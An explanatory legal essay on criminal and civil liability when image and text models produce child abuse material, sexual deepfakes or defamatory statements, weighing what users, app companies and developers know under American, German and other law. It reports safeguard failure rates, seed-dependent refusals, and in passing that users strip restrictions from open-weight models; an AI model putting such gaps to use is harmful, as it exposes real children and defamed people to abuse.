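# Whose knowledge counts when a generative model produces prohibited content

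## Who is involved and what the law means by knowledge

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Some of this output is prohibited content, meaning that the law punishes people for making, possessing or publishing it, or allows claims for damages over it. The main kinds are child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people), copies of protected works, defamatory statements and help with violence. Who is legally responsible for prohibited content often depends on what someone intended, knew or should have known.

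An output usually involves three parties. The user writes the prompt, the deployer is the business that offers the model inside an app or service, and the developer is the business or person that trained the model or substantially modified it. One company can be both deployer and developer, as OpenAI is when people use its models in ChatGPT. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for both whoever develops a system and whoever puts it on the market under its own name. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) splits that term in two. The split also matters for liability, because the two businesses see different things.

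### From training to sharing: the classmate example

Suppose an 18-year-old pupil uploads a photograph of a 16-year-old classmate to an image app and asks for a sexual image of her. A small company runs the app, which sends each request to the servers of the larger company that built the image model. The pupil saves the result and posts it in a group chat.

The example is invented, but plaintiffs in pending suits allege similar facts. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) covers a case in which five plaintiffs allege that perpetrators, including a male friend of one plaintiff, used AI models to turn photographs of minors into abuse images. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that parents and daughters in Pennsylvania sued a private school and several AI companies they did not name,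 alleging that male students made hundreds of sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) is a study of German law by prosecutors, legal scholars and computer scientists. It divides a case involving prohibited AI-generated content into stages, from development to sharing. What each party can know changes at every stage.

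During training, the developer can know what went into the data and what its filters took out. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that it uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, including sexual content involving minors. The pupil and the app company know only what the developer publishes about the training data.

Before release, the developer tests the model and learns how often its safeguards fail. The app company can read the published results, run its own tests and add filters. It may also receive a warning. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, for example, tells businesses that build on its models that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law and should consider possible misuse from the earliest stage. The pupil and any victim may not know whose model the app uses. The first complaint in the class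 action alleged that the perpetrator's app ran on technology licensed from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as SFist reported in *Teens Sue xAI, Allege Grok Powered Third-Party Apps to Create Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). An amended complaint in July alleged that the app also relied on tools from another developer, Stability AI.

The prompt is the first stage at which anyone involved knows about this particular girl. The pupil knows who she is, how old she is and that she did not agree. The app company's servers receive a photograph, a line of text and an account name. The developer's servers receive the photograph and the text, and perhaps what OpenAI calls a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user and lets the developer trace repeated abuse to an account without learning who holds it. Neither company can establish the girl's age from the picture, though a human reviewer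 might well guess that she is a minor.

The pupil sees the image as soon as the model produces it, while the two companies may hold a copy and a classifier's score. In the system that OpenAI describes, one check screens the request before generation, and a monitoring model then examines the inputs and the finished picture. An image that reaches the pupil has therefore passed every check, so the automated systems give the developer the least warning about the images that do harm.

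When the pupil posts the picture in a third company's chat service, neither the app company nor the developer learns of it. The app company may learn of it if the app has its own gallery or share button. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that under German law, a provider who knows that users share abuse images through its service, and allows it, may be liable for helping to distribute the images as well as for helping to create them.

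### Why generating differs from hosting

A website that stores users' files holds items that already exist, each with a location that a victim or police officer can point to. Software can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI recommends this technique to app companies but notes that it identifies known material, and that classifiers are needed to detect new material. The picture of the classmate did not exist before the pupil asked for it, so no list contained its fingerprint and nobody could have sent a notice about it.

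The prompt also doesn't fully determine the output. An image model starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with a different seed. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports running 256 test prompts through one model with 16 seeds each. For 57% of the prompts no seed gave an unsafe image, for 2% every seed did, and for 40% the result depended on the seed. Refusals by text models vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which covers models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped between seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at the least random setting and 19.4% at the most random one tested. A single trial of a prompt agreed with the verdict of repeated trials 92.5% of the time. A developer who tries the pupil's request once and sees a refusal therefore has some evidence that the model tends to refuse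 it, but can't be sure that it will refuse the pupil.

A developer does know an error rate. OpenAI tested its image system on prompts that its staff had designed to provoke violations. Across all categories, 1.09% of prompts to the main model and 1.41% of prompts to a second model led to a violating image that the safeguards would have let through. For sexual content, the main model's rate was 0.52%. The company cautions that these rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Outsiders can also measure error rates. *InGuard* (2026) gives rates between 30.5% and 76.9% for five other image models on 2,400 pornographic prompts. The two tests cannot be used to rank the companies because the prompts differed and OpenAI counted only images that had passed all its filters.

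The contrast with hosting has limits. A company that generates images receives the request before the image exists and can refuse it, which a host of finished files can never do. Once the app company stores the image or displays it to others, it is hosting a file like any other, and a notice can identify that file.

### The ladder of mental states

The standard American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many states have drawn on. It defines four levels of culpability and, in narrow circumstances, allows liability without any of them.

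| State of mind | Definition in the *Model Penal Code* | In the classmate example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to act in that way or to cause that result. | The pupil wants a sexual image of this girl. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the relevant facts, or aware that the result is practically certain. | An employee of the app company reads the request, understands it and lets it through. |
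| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. | The app's manager sees tests in which the app undresses schoolchildren, and launches it without a filter. |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. | The manager never thinks about misuse and runs no tests. |
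| Strict liability | No state of mind needs proof. | The app company is liable because its service produced the image. |

A higher state of mind always satisfies a lower requirement, so proof that the pupil acted with purpose also proves recklessness. If a criminal statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough under the Code. The Code limits strict liability, which it calls absolute liability, to minor violations and to other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. Negligence under the Code is also harder to prove than ordinary civil negligence, because it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care.

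Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person was actually aware of the risk. Conditional intent in German law and willful blindness in American law both fall between recklessness and knowledge. Under a related provision of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

The Code applies these states to each element of an offense separately. The pupil may make the image purposely while merely knowing the girl's age. An employee at the app company may know that a request is sexual but be only negligent about whether the person in the photograph is a child.

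### Knowledge of what, and whose word for it

Specific knowledge is knowledge of a particular wrongful item or user, while general knowledge is awareness that some misuse happens. The app company has specific knowledge if the girl's mother writes to it with the picture attached, and general knowledge if its managers have read that pupils use such apps on their classmates.

The law also distinguishes actual knowledge, which is real awareness, from constructive knowledge, which it attributes to a person because a reasonable person in that position would have had it. Suppose the pupil had sent two hundred similar requests, the app had flagged them all, and nobody had reviewed them. The company's staff would lack actual knowledge of this user, but a court could find constructive knowledge, and that knowledge would be specific.

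Error rates make general knowledge unusually precise. If a thousand prompts each had an independent 0.52% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9948^1000, or about 99.5%. A developer with that figure is practically certain that some user will obtain a violating image, but knows nothing about the classmate. The words "practically certain" in the Code's definition of knowledge do not settle whether certainty that some violation will occur is enough. If it is, every developer that measures its failures and releases the model anyway has knowledge of the result. If the law instead requires awareness of the particular image, hardly any developer has knowledge before a complaint arrives.

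The class action alleges both general and specific knowledge. On general knowledge, Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, asserts that xAI and Stability AI knew that models able to make explicit deepfakes of adults could also make them of children. According to Michigan Public, the complaint also alleges that one user made about 7,000 sexual images from a single photograph of his stepdaughter at about age 11, and that xAI sent the authorities one tip about her, after a particularly violent request. If that is true, xAI had specific knowledge of at least that request. It is a separate question whether it also knew of the thousands of other images. The company, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment.

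### Primary and secondary liability

A person who directly commits a wrong bears primary liability. A person can bear secondary liability for a wrong that someone else commits, for example by helping them commit it. The distinction affects the mental state at issue, because a helper's state of mind must usually extend to what the other person is doing.

In their analysis of German law on abuse images, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues treat the user as the primary offender because the user starts the generation. The person legally responsible for the model may be liable for aiding and abetting. Only individuals can commit crimes in Germany, so at a company that person would be its legal representative. If a third party has modified the model, liability for aiding shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. A provider can also become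 a primary offender, for instance by selling users' histories while aware that they contain abuse images.

The American plaintiffs dispute that the user alone produces the image. They accuse the companies themselves of producing child sexual abuse material, a claim of primary liability, and add claims of negligence and defective design. On their account the developer resembles a photographer working to order, while the rival account compares it to a camera maker. Unlike a camera maker, however, the operator of a hosted model sees the request and has the chance to refuse it.

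### The required state of mind varies with the content

American law has a rule for every level of fault. Federal statutes punish those who knowingly receive, distribute or possess child sexual abuse material, and German law likewise excludes liability for negligence.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of 2025 makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable person. The other requirements depend on whether that person is an adult or a minor. If the victim is an adult who did not consent, it is enough that the publication causes harm, even if the publisher did not intend any. If the victim is a minor, the prosecutor must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. For authentic intimate images of adults, one element is met if the publisher "reasonably should have known" that the person expected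 privacy, which is a negligence standard. These offenses exclude images that already count as child pornography, which older statutes cover.

The act criminalizes publishing, so a user who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it does not commit the crime. The pupil's group chat is a harder case because, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish".

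In defamation law, the standard depends on who the plaintiff is. Under the line of cases that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official or public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Most states require private persons to prove only negligence. Copyright is stricter, because someone who directly copies a protected work infringes even without knowing it. A federal statute on bomb-making instructions requires much more, either an intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime or knowledge that the recipient plans to do so. A developer who was only slightly aware of a defamatory output, an infringing one and one with bomb-making instructions could therefore be in a very different legal position for each.

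### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How much the two companies can know about the pupil depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, where requests leave records. For businesses that use its models through its programming interface, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The company keeps those images for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

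Other developers release their model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. If the pupil runs such a model on his own computer, no company holds a log of what he did. If the app company runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, it can have full records while the developer has none. Michigan Public notes that the maker of an open-weight model generally cannot see users' queries, and that users can remove the model's restrictions much more easily.

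For legal purposes, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues judge the adequacy of a developer's safeguards at the moment of download if the developer loses control then, and at each request if it keeps control. They advise providers to prefer hosting because it allows them to act against misuse, but they also note that hosting can make a provider aware of abuse and so create duties to report or prevent it.

A developer of downloadable weights can still have general knowledge, nearly all of it from training, testing and public reports. The allegations against Stability AI concern this kind of knowledge. The company said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 of its Stable Diffusion model, and users complained. The plaintiffs allege that it could have restricted its more recent models too and chose not to. Stability AI replied that it has "implemented robust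 safeguards" and called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong".

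## Whether a model's or a company's information counts as someone's knowledge

Most prohibited output reaches the user without any employee having seen it. In the classmate example, a classifier scored the picture and a server sent it to the user, and the people who built both may not have known about it. If a statute punishes only those who act "knowingly", a court has to decide whose knowledge counts before it can consider what they knew.

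The model itself cannot be the one whose knowledge counts, because American law treats software as property. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood by statute. The European Parliament once suggested exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. That leaves human beings, and prosecutors can end up charging the person closest to the harm. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver.

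The person closest to a prohibited image is the user, who usually knows what they asked for. It is harder to judge what the companies know, because they hold a great deal of information that no one there has read.

### How a company knows things

Under the basic American rule, courts treat an employee's knowledge as the company's if the employee acquired it while doing their job. If a moderator at the app company opens the picture of the classmate and recognizes what it is, that knowledge counts as the company's, even if the moderator tells nobody.

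Other countries are stricter. English criminal law traditionally required prosecutors to prove that someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will" had the guilty mind, though Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023. Under German criminal law, nobody can be convicted based on knowledge scattered across a firm unless one person holds enough of it.

American courts have sometimes gone further and combined what several employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

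The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let the jury convict it for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability just because no single employee had combined it.

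Critics of the doctrine can point to the facts of the case. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed her, one employee knew everything that mattered, and there was no need to combine what different employees knew. The same jury, however, acquitted the head teller of aiding the bank's failure to report. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the doctrine was largely a myth, because the decisions lawyers cited for it involved companies that had deliberately avoided learning the facts. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to apply collective knowledge to SAIC, a contractor accused of making false claims for government money. The court thought that doing so would allow liability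 for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that the statute did not cover.

The employees' combined knowledge was not enough to convict the bank, because the reporting law also required the bank to have acted willfully. The judge treated willfulness as a separate question. The jury had to find either that an employee willfully failed to file or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

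Suppose a support worker at the app company reads an email from the classmate's mother giving the girl's age and the pupil's name. An engineer sees that an account in that name has set off the sexual-content filter twelve times, and a third employee knows that the filter lets most such pictures through. None of them knows that the app is making sexual images of a 16-year-old. On the Boston court's reasoning, the company does know. If the statute requires only knowledge, no separate willfulness test would protect the company from being convicted because its employees failed to put their information together. Courts have good reason to be warier of combining employees' knowledge under such a statute.

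### Training data and risk scores as knowledge

Every version of the doctrine so far involves a person who has read or heard something. Mukherjee and Chang extend the doctrine to information that only a machine has processed. They propose that courts use a system's design and records as evidence of human fault: its goals to show intent, its predictions to show foresight, and its safeguards to show care. Their argument about foresight runs roughly as follows.

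1. Courts accept a company's internal risk studies as evidence of what it knew or could have known. The best-known example is Ford's cost-benefit analysis of the fuel system in the Pinto.
2. The law holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and charges sellers with what reasonable testing would reveal.
3. Training data, risk scores and logged warnings are comparable to internal studies. The developer collected or generated them, and a court can order their disclosure.
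4. A company that has a warning must act on it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners were at fault for lacking radios that would have brought them storm warnings, even though few others in the trade had them. A developer is arguably in a worse position, because it already holds the warning and ignores it.
5. A developer therefore has constructive knowledge of risks that its training data reflect or that its own system flagged.

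The conclusion is about what a developer should have known, so it could support a negligence claim but would not satisfy a criminal statute that requires actual knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang also compare the system's records with the collective knowledge in the Boston case. That comparison is weaker because the court there added up what employees knew, while a log may have no readers, unlike the Pinto analysis, which people wrote and read.

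#### A fact in the training data

Suppose the training data includes a school yearbook page with the classmate's name, photograph and age. If everything in the data counts as the developer's knowledge, the developer knew she was 16.

The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have caught by checking stories in its own files. The Court held that having those stories on file did not show that the Times knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. A newspaper's archive is far easier to search than a model's training data and contains fewer contradictions.

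*Sullivan* concerned actual knowledge, so it does not rule out constructive knowledge. But no reasonable developer could check every picture that users upload against billions of web pages. A rule that treated developers as knowing every fact in their data would come close to strict liability, because that data contains most facts about most people with any public record.

Mukherjee and Chang write more modestly of data "reflecting known risks" and leave the exact limits to the courts. On that reading, a developer whose data include hundreds of news reports about pupils using AI to make fake nude images of classmates can't call the practice unforeseeable. That argument is sound, but the training data add little to it, since the developer's managers could have read the same reports in the newspaper.

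#### A flagged output that the system delivers anyway

The argument is much stronger for risk scores. Suppose the developer's classifier gives the picture of the classmate a 0.7 for sexual content involving a minor, and the system blocks only pictures that score 0.9 or more. The score is a warning about this particular picture, it existed before the system delivered the picture, and the developer built the classifier to produce such warnings.

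How much a classifier's flag proves depends on how rare the prohibited content is. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are for an abuse image, and that the classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 prohibited requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so the chance that any given flag is correct is 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.9%. If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless requests, the chance rises to about 49%. The same arithmetic applies to real classifiers. A flag from the less accurate classifier is a reason to look, but it would be odd to call it knowledge when it is wrong 99 times in 100. A flag from the more accurate one comes closer to the "high probability" that the *Model Penal Code* can treat as knowledge, but under the Code a person must be aware of that probability.

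But somebody at the developer chose 0.9 as the cutoff. That person may have seen test results showing what share of pictures scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 were prohibited. If half were, they knew when they set the cutoff that the system would deliver many prohibited pictures, although they knew nothing about this girl. The score on her picture then links a particular output to a human decision about a class of outputs, which seems a more natural use of the score than treating it as a thought the company had.

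Mukherjee and Chang say a developer is not at fault if neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions revealed a risk, so they insist their proposal is not strict liability. They also concede that some unexpected behavior will be hard to trace to any design choice. They answer the objection that their approach would discourage innovation by arguing that legal uncertainty and public distrust discourage it more, and that a developer could use good records in its own defense. A more difficult objection is that a company can avoid collecting scores if scores count against it. The tugboat case partly answers this, because failing to acquire a standard means of warning can itself be negligent.

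### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the leading case on what an automated system's owner knew, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. The case arose from 13 cryptocurrency trades on Quoine's exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that placed orders without human involvement. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency) when the exchange showed too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine emptied its order book and forced two other customers to buy at whatever price was available. They paid B2C2 about 250 times the market rate.

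Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defense was that B2C2 knew or should have known that the buyers had made a mistake, which can be grounds for undoing a contract. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority held that for a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, a court should examine the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the contract is made. Someone who learns of a mistake in that period and leaves the program running to exploit it would also have the necessary knowledge.

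The majority asked whether Boonen, the programmer, had known or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen the particular mistake. The majority found that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm, and had thought such a trade unlikely, so Quoine lost on this point. Lord Mance dissented and would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices. Such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

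The majority's rule is harder to apply to a language or image model, mainly because no one at the image developer typed in the picture of the classmate or could have predicted it by reading the model's weights. Boonen, by contrast, typed the number 10 into his program and could explain why. Hundreds of people, each with different knowledge, may have shaped the model's behavior by choosing data, grading answers and setting filters. Randomness is a smaller problem, because fixing the seed makes a model's output largely repeatable. Kingsley Napley, an English law firm, observed after the trial in *Quoine* that the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. The trial court left such cases to later judges.

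Parts of the majority's approach would still work. The majority accepted knowledge of a type of event as enough, so a court could consider whether a developer knew of a type of output. The programmer of an app that only undresses people in photographs can hardly expect anything but sexual images, many of them made without consent. Almost all of a general image model's output is lawful, so a test modeled on whether "only" a mistaken buyer would accept the price would nearly always favor its developer. The rule on later knowledge may matter more in practice, since developers keep monitoring and updating hosted models after release. An engineer who learns that a certain phrasing defeats the filter, and still hasn't fixed the problem a month later, resembles the trader who spots the mistake and lets the program run.

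### "A tool, not a person"

In August 2026, an American appeals court considered instead who had acted. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March, a trial court barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

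The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted the ban. The act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, accessed the site, because the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the act could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using such an assistant.

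The phrase has limited significance because the court was deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, on an early record and under one statute. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The judges decided who had accessed a computer and did not need to decide what anyone knew. Shumaker, a law firm, noted that statutes based on what a person "knows" or "intends" may raise the same problem of attribution.

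The technical details would also work against the companies in the classmate example, because the picture came from the developer's own servers and the developer could not say that the pupil's computer did everything that mattered. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' machines, and that the judges left open whether a provider's control over an agent could amount to access. Wu would replace the technical test with one from agency law, the law on acting for others, and ask whose task the software was carrying out. A provider that merely carried out the user's task would share the user's right to enter, while one that used the session for its own projects would not. That may be a sensible rule for access to websites, but it doesn't transfer well to prohibited content, because a company can carry out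 a user's task faithfully while knowing that the task is a crime.

Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help. He expects courts to treat providers as the legally relevant actor once they pass a threshold that nobody has yet defined. Courts have long faced a similar question about who makes a copy when a customer presses a button on a company's machine.

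### A false statement that nobody at the company made

In a defamation case, a court ruled directly on what an AI company knew. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl soon found that the answer was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

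In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a trial judge ruled for the company without a trial. The judge found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings he had seen and the real complaint in front of him, and that Walters had no recoverable losses. Either finding was enough to decide the case, but the judge also discussed fault.

As a public figure, Walters had to meet the *Sullivan* standard by showing that OpenAI knew the statement about him was false or was reckless about whether it was. He relied on OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts. The judge held that this general knowledge was not enough, since nobody at OpenAI had been aware of the statement. Walters also failed under the lower standard of negligence, because he had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce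 errors and warn users. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make every developer of such a model liable however careful it was.

The court's reasoning on actual knowledge follows *Sullivan* closely and is hard to fault. Its finding on negligence depends more on the evidence Walters offered, and a plaintiff who could identify a cheap, effective safeguard that OpenAI had omitted might do better. The decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

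A person who has already complained to the company has a stronger case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that Meta's chatbot kept linking him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol after he had told the company that this was false. If so, Meta's staff would have had actual knowledge of a specific falsehood, and a court would have had to decide whether letting the chatbot repeat it was at least reckless. The two sides settled in August 2025, before any court reached that question.

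### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that the law stop looking for a state of mind behind each output. They start from the premise that today's AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depends on intention, a business can avoid liability by giving a risky job to software. The law already has two ways of dealing with actors whose state of mind it can't or won't examine. It can presume that they intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can hold them to an objective standard such as reasonable care.

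Ayres and Balkin would apply these methods to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI, much as the law holds an employer responsible for a risky employee. Nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. In copyright, for example, they would expect companies to take a series of reasonable steps to reduce infringement, even though no step removes the risk entirely.

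In the case of the classmate's picture, a court would consider whether a careful developer would have blocked the picture or set a lower cutoff. It would no longer need to decide whether a score of 0.7 counted as knowledge. The score would still be evidence of how large the risk was and how easily the developer could have reduced it.

The proposal fits civil negligence claims best and is harder to apply where the law requires a guilty mind. *Sullivan* rests on the First Amendment, so a court can't let a public figure win by proving carelessness just because software wrote the statement. Criminal statutes that use the word "knowingly" raise a similar difficulty, since a judge who replaced knowledge with a reasonable-care standard would be creating a broader crime than the legislature did.

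The comparison with employees is also imperfect. As Mukherjee and Chang note, a legal agent must consent to act for someone else and owes them loyalty, and software can neither consent nor owe loyalty. An employee also normally has one employer, whereas the model that made the picture was serving the pupil, the app company and the developer at once. Calling the model a risky agent does not settle which of them is the principal, or how they should share responsibility if all three are.

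Finally, under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, plaintiffs would not have to prove a guilty mind, but they would still have to prove what a careful developer would have done. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of this.

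## Intent in criminal law, for users and for those who supply the tool

The user is the easiest party to prosecute over an AI-generated abuse image. One person wrote the prompt, saw the result and decided what to do with it, so prosecutors do not have to piece together what a company knew.

The leading American case is the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). According to the government, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that let it depict genitals. He then allegedly wrote prompts for realistic sexual images of young children and used negative prompts, which list what the model should leave out, to exclude adults. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram account that had apparently sent such images to a minor. The Independent reported that police linked the account to Anderegg and found more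 than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many showing child sexual abuse.

### What prosecutors must prove about a user

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with knowingly producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and with knowingly transferring them to a child under 16. Sexual material is obscene, roughly, if it is patently offensive and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The statute applies even if the child depicted does not exist, and the government concedes that it cannot link these images to a real child.

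"Knowingly" refers to the facts, not the law. The Supreme Court held in *Hamling v. United States* (1974) that a defendant must know what the material contains but need not know it is legally obscene. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), it read a similar statute on child pornography to require knowledge that the person shown was a minor. Prosecutors do not have to prove why Anderegg wanted the images, although the negative prompts, if he wrote them, suggest he was aiming for children. A good motive does not remove knowledge, which is why UK developers could not lawfully test their own models for such images, according to *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* in Today's Family Lawyer.

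The possession charge failed for a reason unrelated to Anderegg's state of mind. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. It later allowed states to ban private possession of abuse images of real children, but in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it refused to treat virtual images the same way. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge on this basis in 2025, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, affirmed on August 25, 2026. The judges had "some concerns" about the distinctions in the older cases but considered themselves bound by those cases. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge, in a separate opinion, asked for more guidance from the Supreme Court. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

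The decision protects very little of what users do. The other three charges stand, so a user may have a right to keep such images at home and still face five to 20 years in prison for making them. Anderegg also ran the model on his own laptop, whereas a hosted model sends the image to the user over the internet. In the 1970s the Supreme Court refused to extend *Stanley* to shipping or importing obscene material. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), where a man had been convicted of receiving obscene anime images, the Eighth Circuit reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children depicted are real or fictional.

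The pupil who made the picture of his classmate would have even less protection. Federal law defines child pornography to include a picture altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct, and the Supreme Court left that part of the definition in place in *Free Speech Coalition*.

### An innocent prompt with an illegal result

Suppose a parent asks an image app for a picture of a child playing on a beach, and the app returns four pictures, one of which is a sexual image of the child. The parent caused the app to make an illegal picture but had no idea that it would. A charge of knowingly producing the image should fail, even if a more careful person would have chosen an app with better filters.

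Once the parent has seen the picture, saving it would be knowing possession, subject to whatever protection *Stanley* gives. Federal law offers a defense to people who had fewer than three such images and promptly deleted or reported them without showing them to anyone but the police. An app that returns four pictures at a time can put an innocent user over this limit with one prompt. That user would have to argue that they never knowingly possessed the pictures. The argument is good if they closed the window at once, but weaker if they knew the app had stored copies in their gallery.

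A second attempt is harder to judge. The parent now knows what the prompt can produce, but a new random seed may well give a harmless picture, and the parent could sincerely be trying to get one. If someone runs the prompt twenty times and saves only the illegal results, a jury can infer that they wanted those. Companies that host models often keep a history of prompts, which gives prosecutors unusually direct evidence of what a user wanted. That history could equally help the parent by showing that they asked for a picture of a day at the beach.

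### Helping someone else commit a crime

A supplier usually enters a criminal case as the user's helper. Federal law punishes a person who aids and abets a crime as if they had committed it themselves. Prosecutors must prove that:

1. someone committed the crime;
2. the defendant did something to further it;
3. the defendant intended to help bring it about.

The third element, intent, causes most of the difficulty in AI cases. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and courts still use those words. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing in advance what it involves, has the necessary intent. It left open whether a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used" also has that intent.

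The Court has since decided two cases about businesses that knew some of their customers were criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They relied on a federal statute that allows damages against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their services and had done too little to remove it.

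The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The Islamic State had the same access to the platforms as everybody else, the recommendation algorithms treated its posts like any others, and the relatives could not connect the companies' services to this particular attack. The Court also explained that if the link between the help and the wrong is weak, a plaintiff needs stronger proof that the defendant meant to take part.

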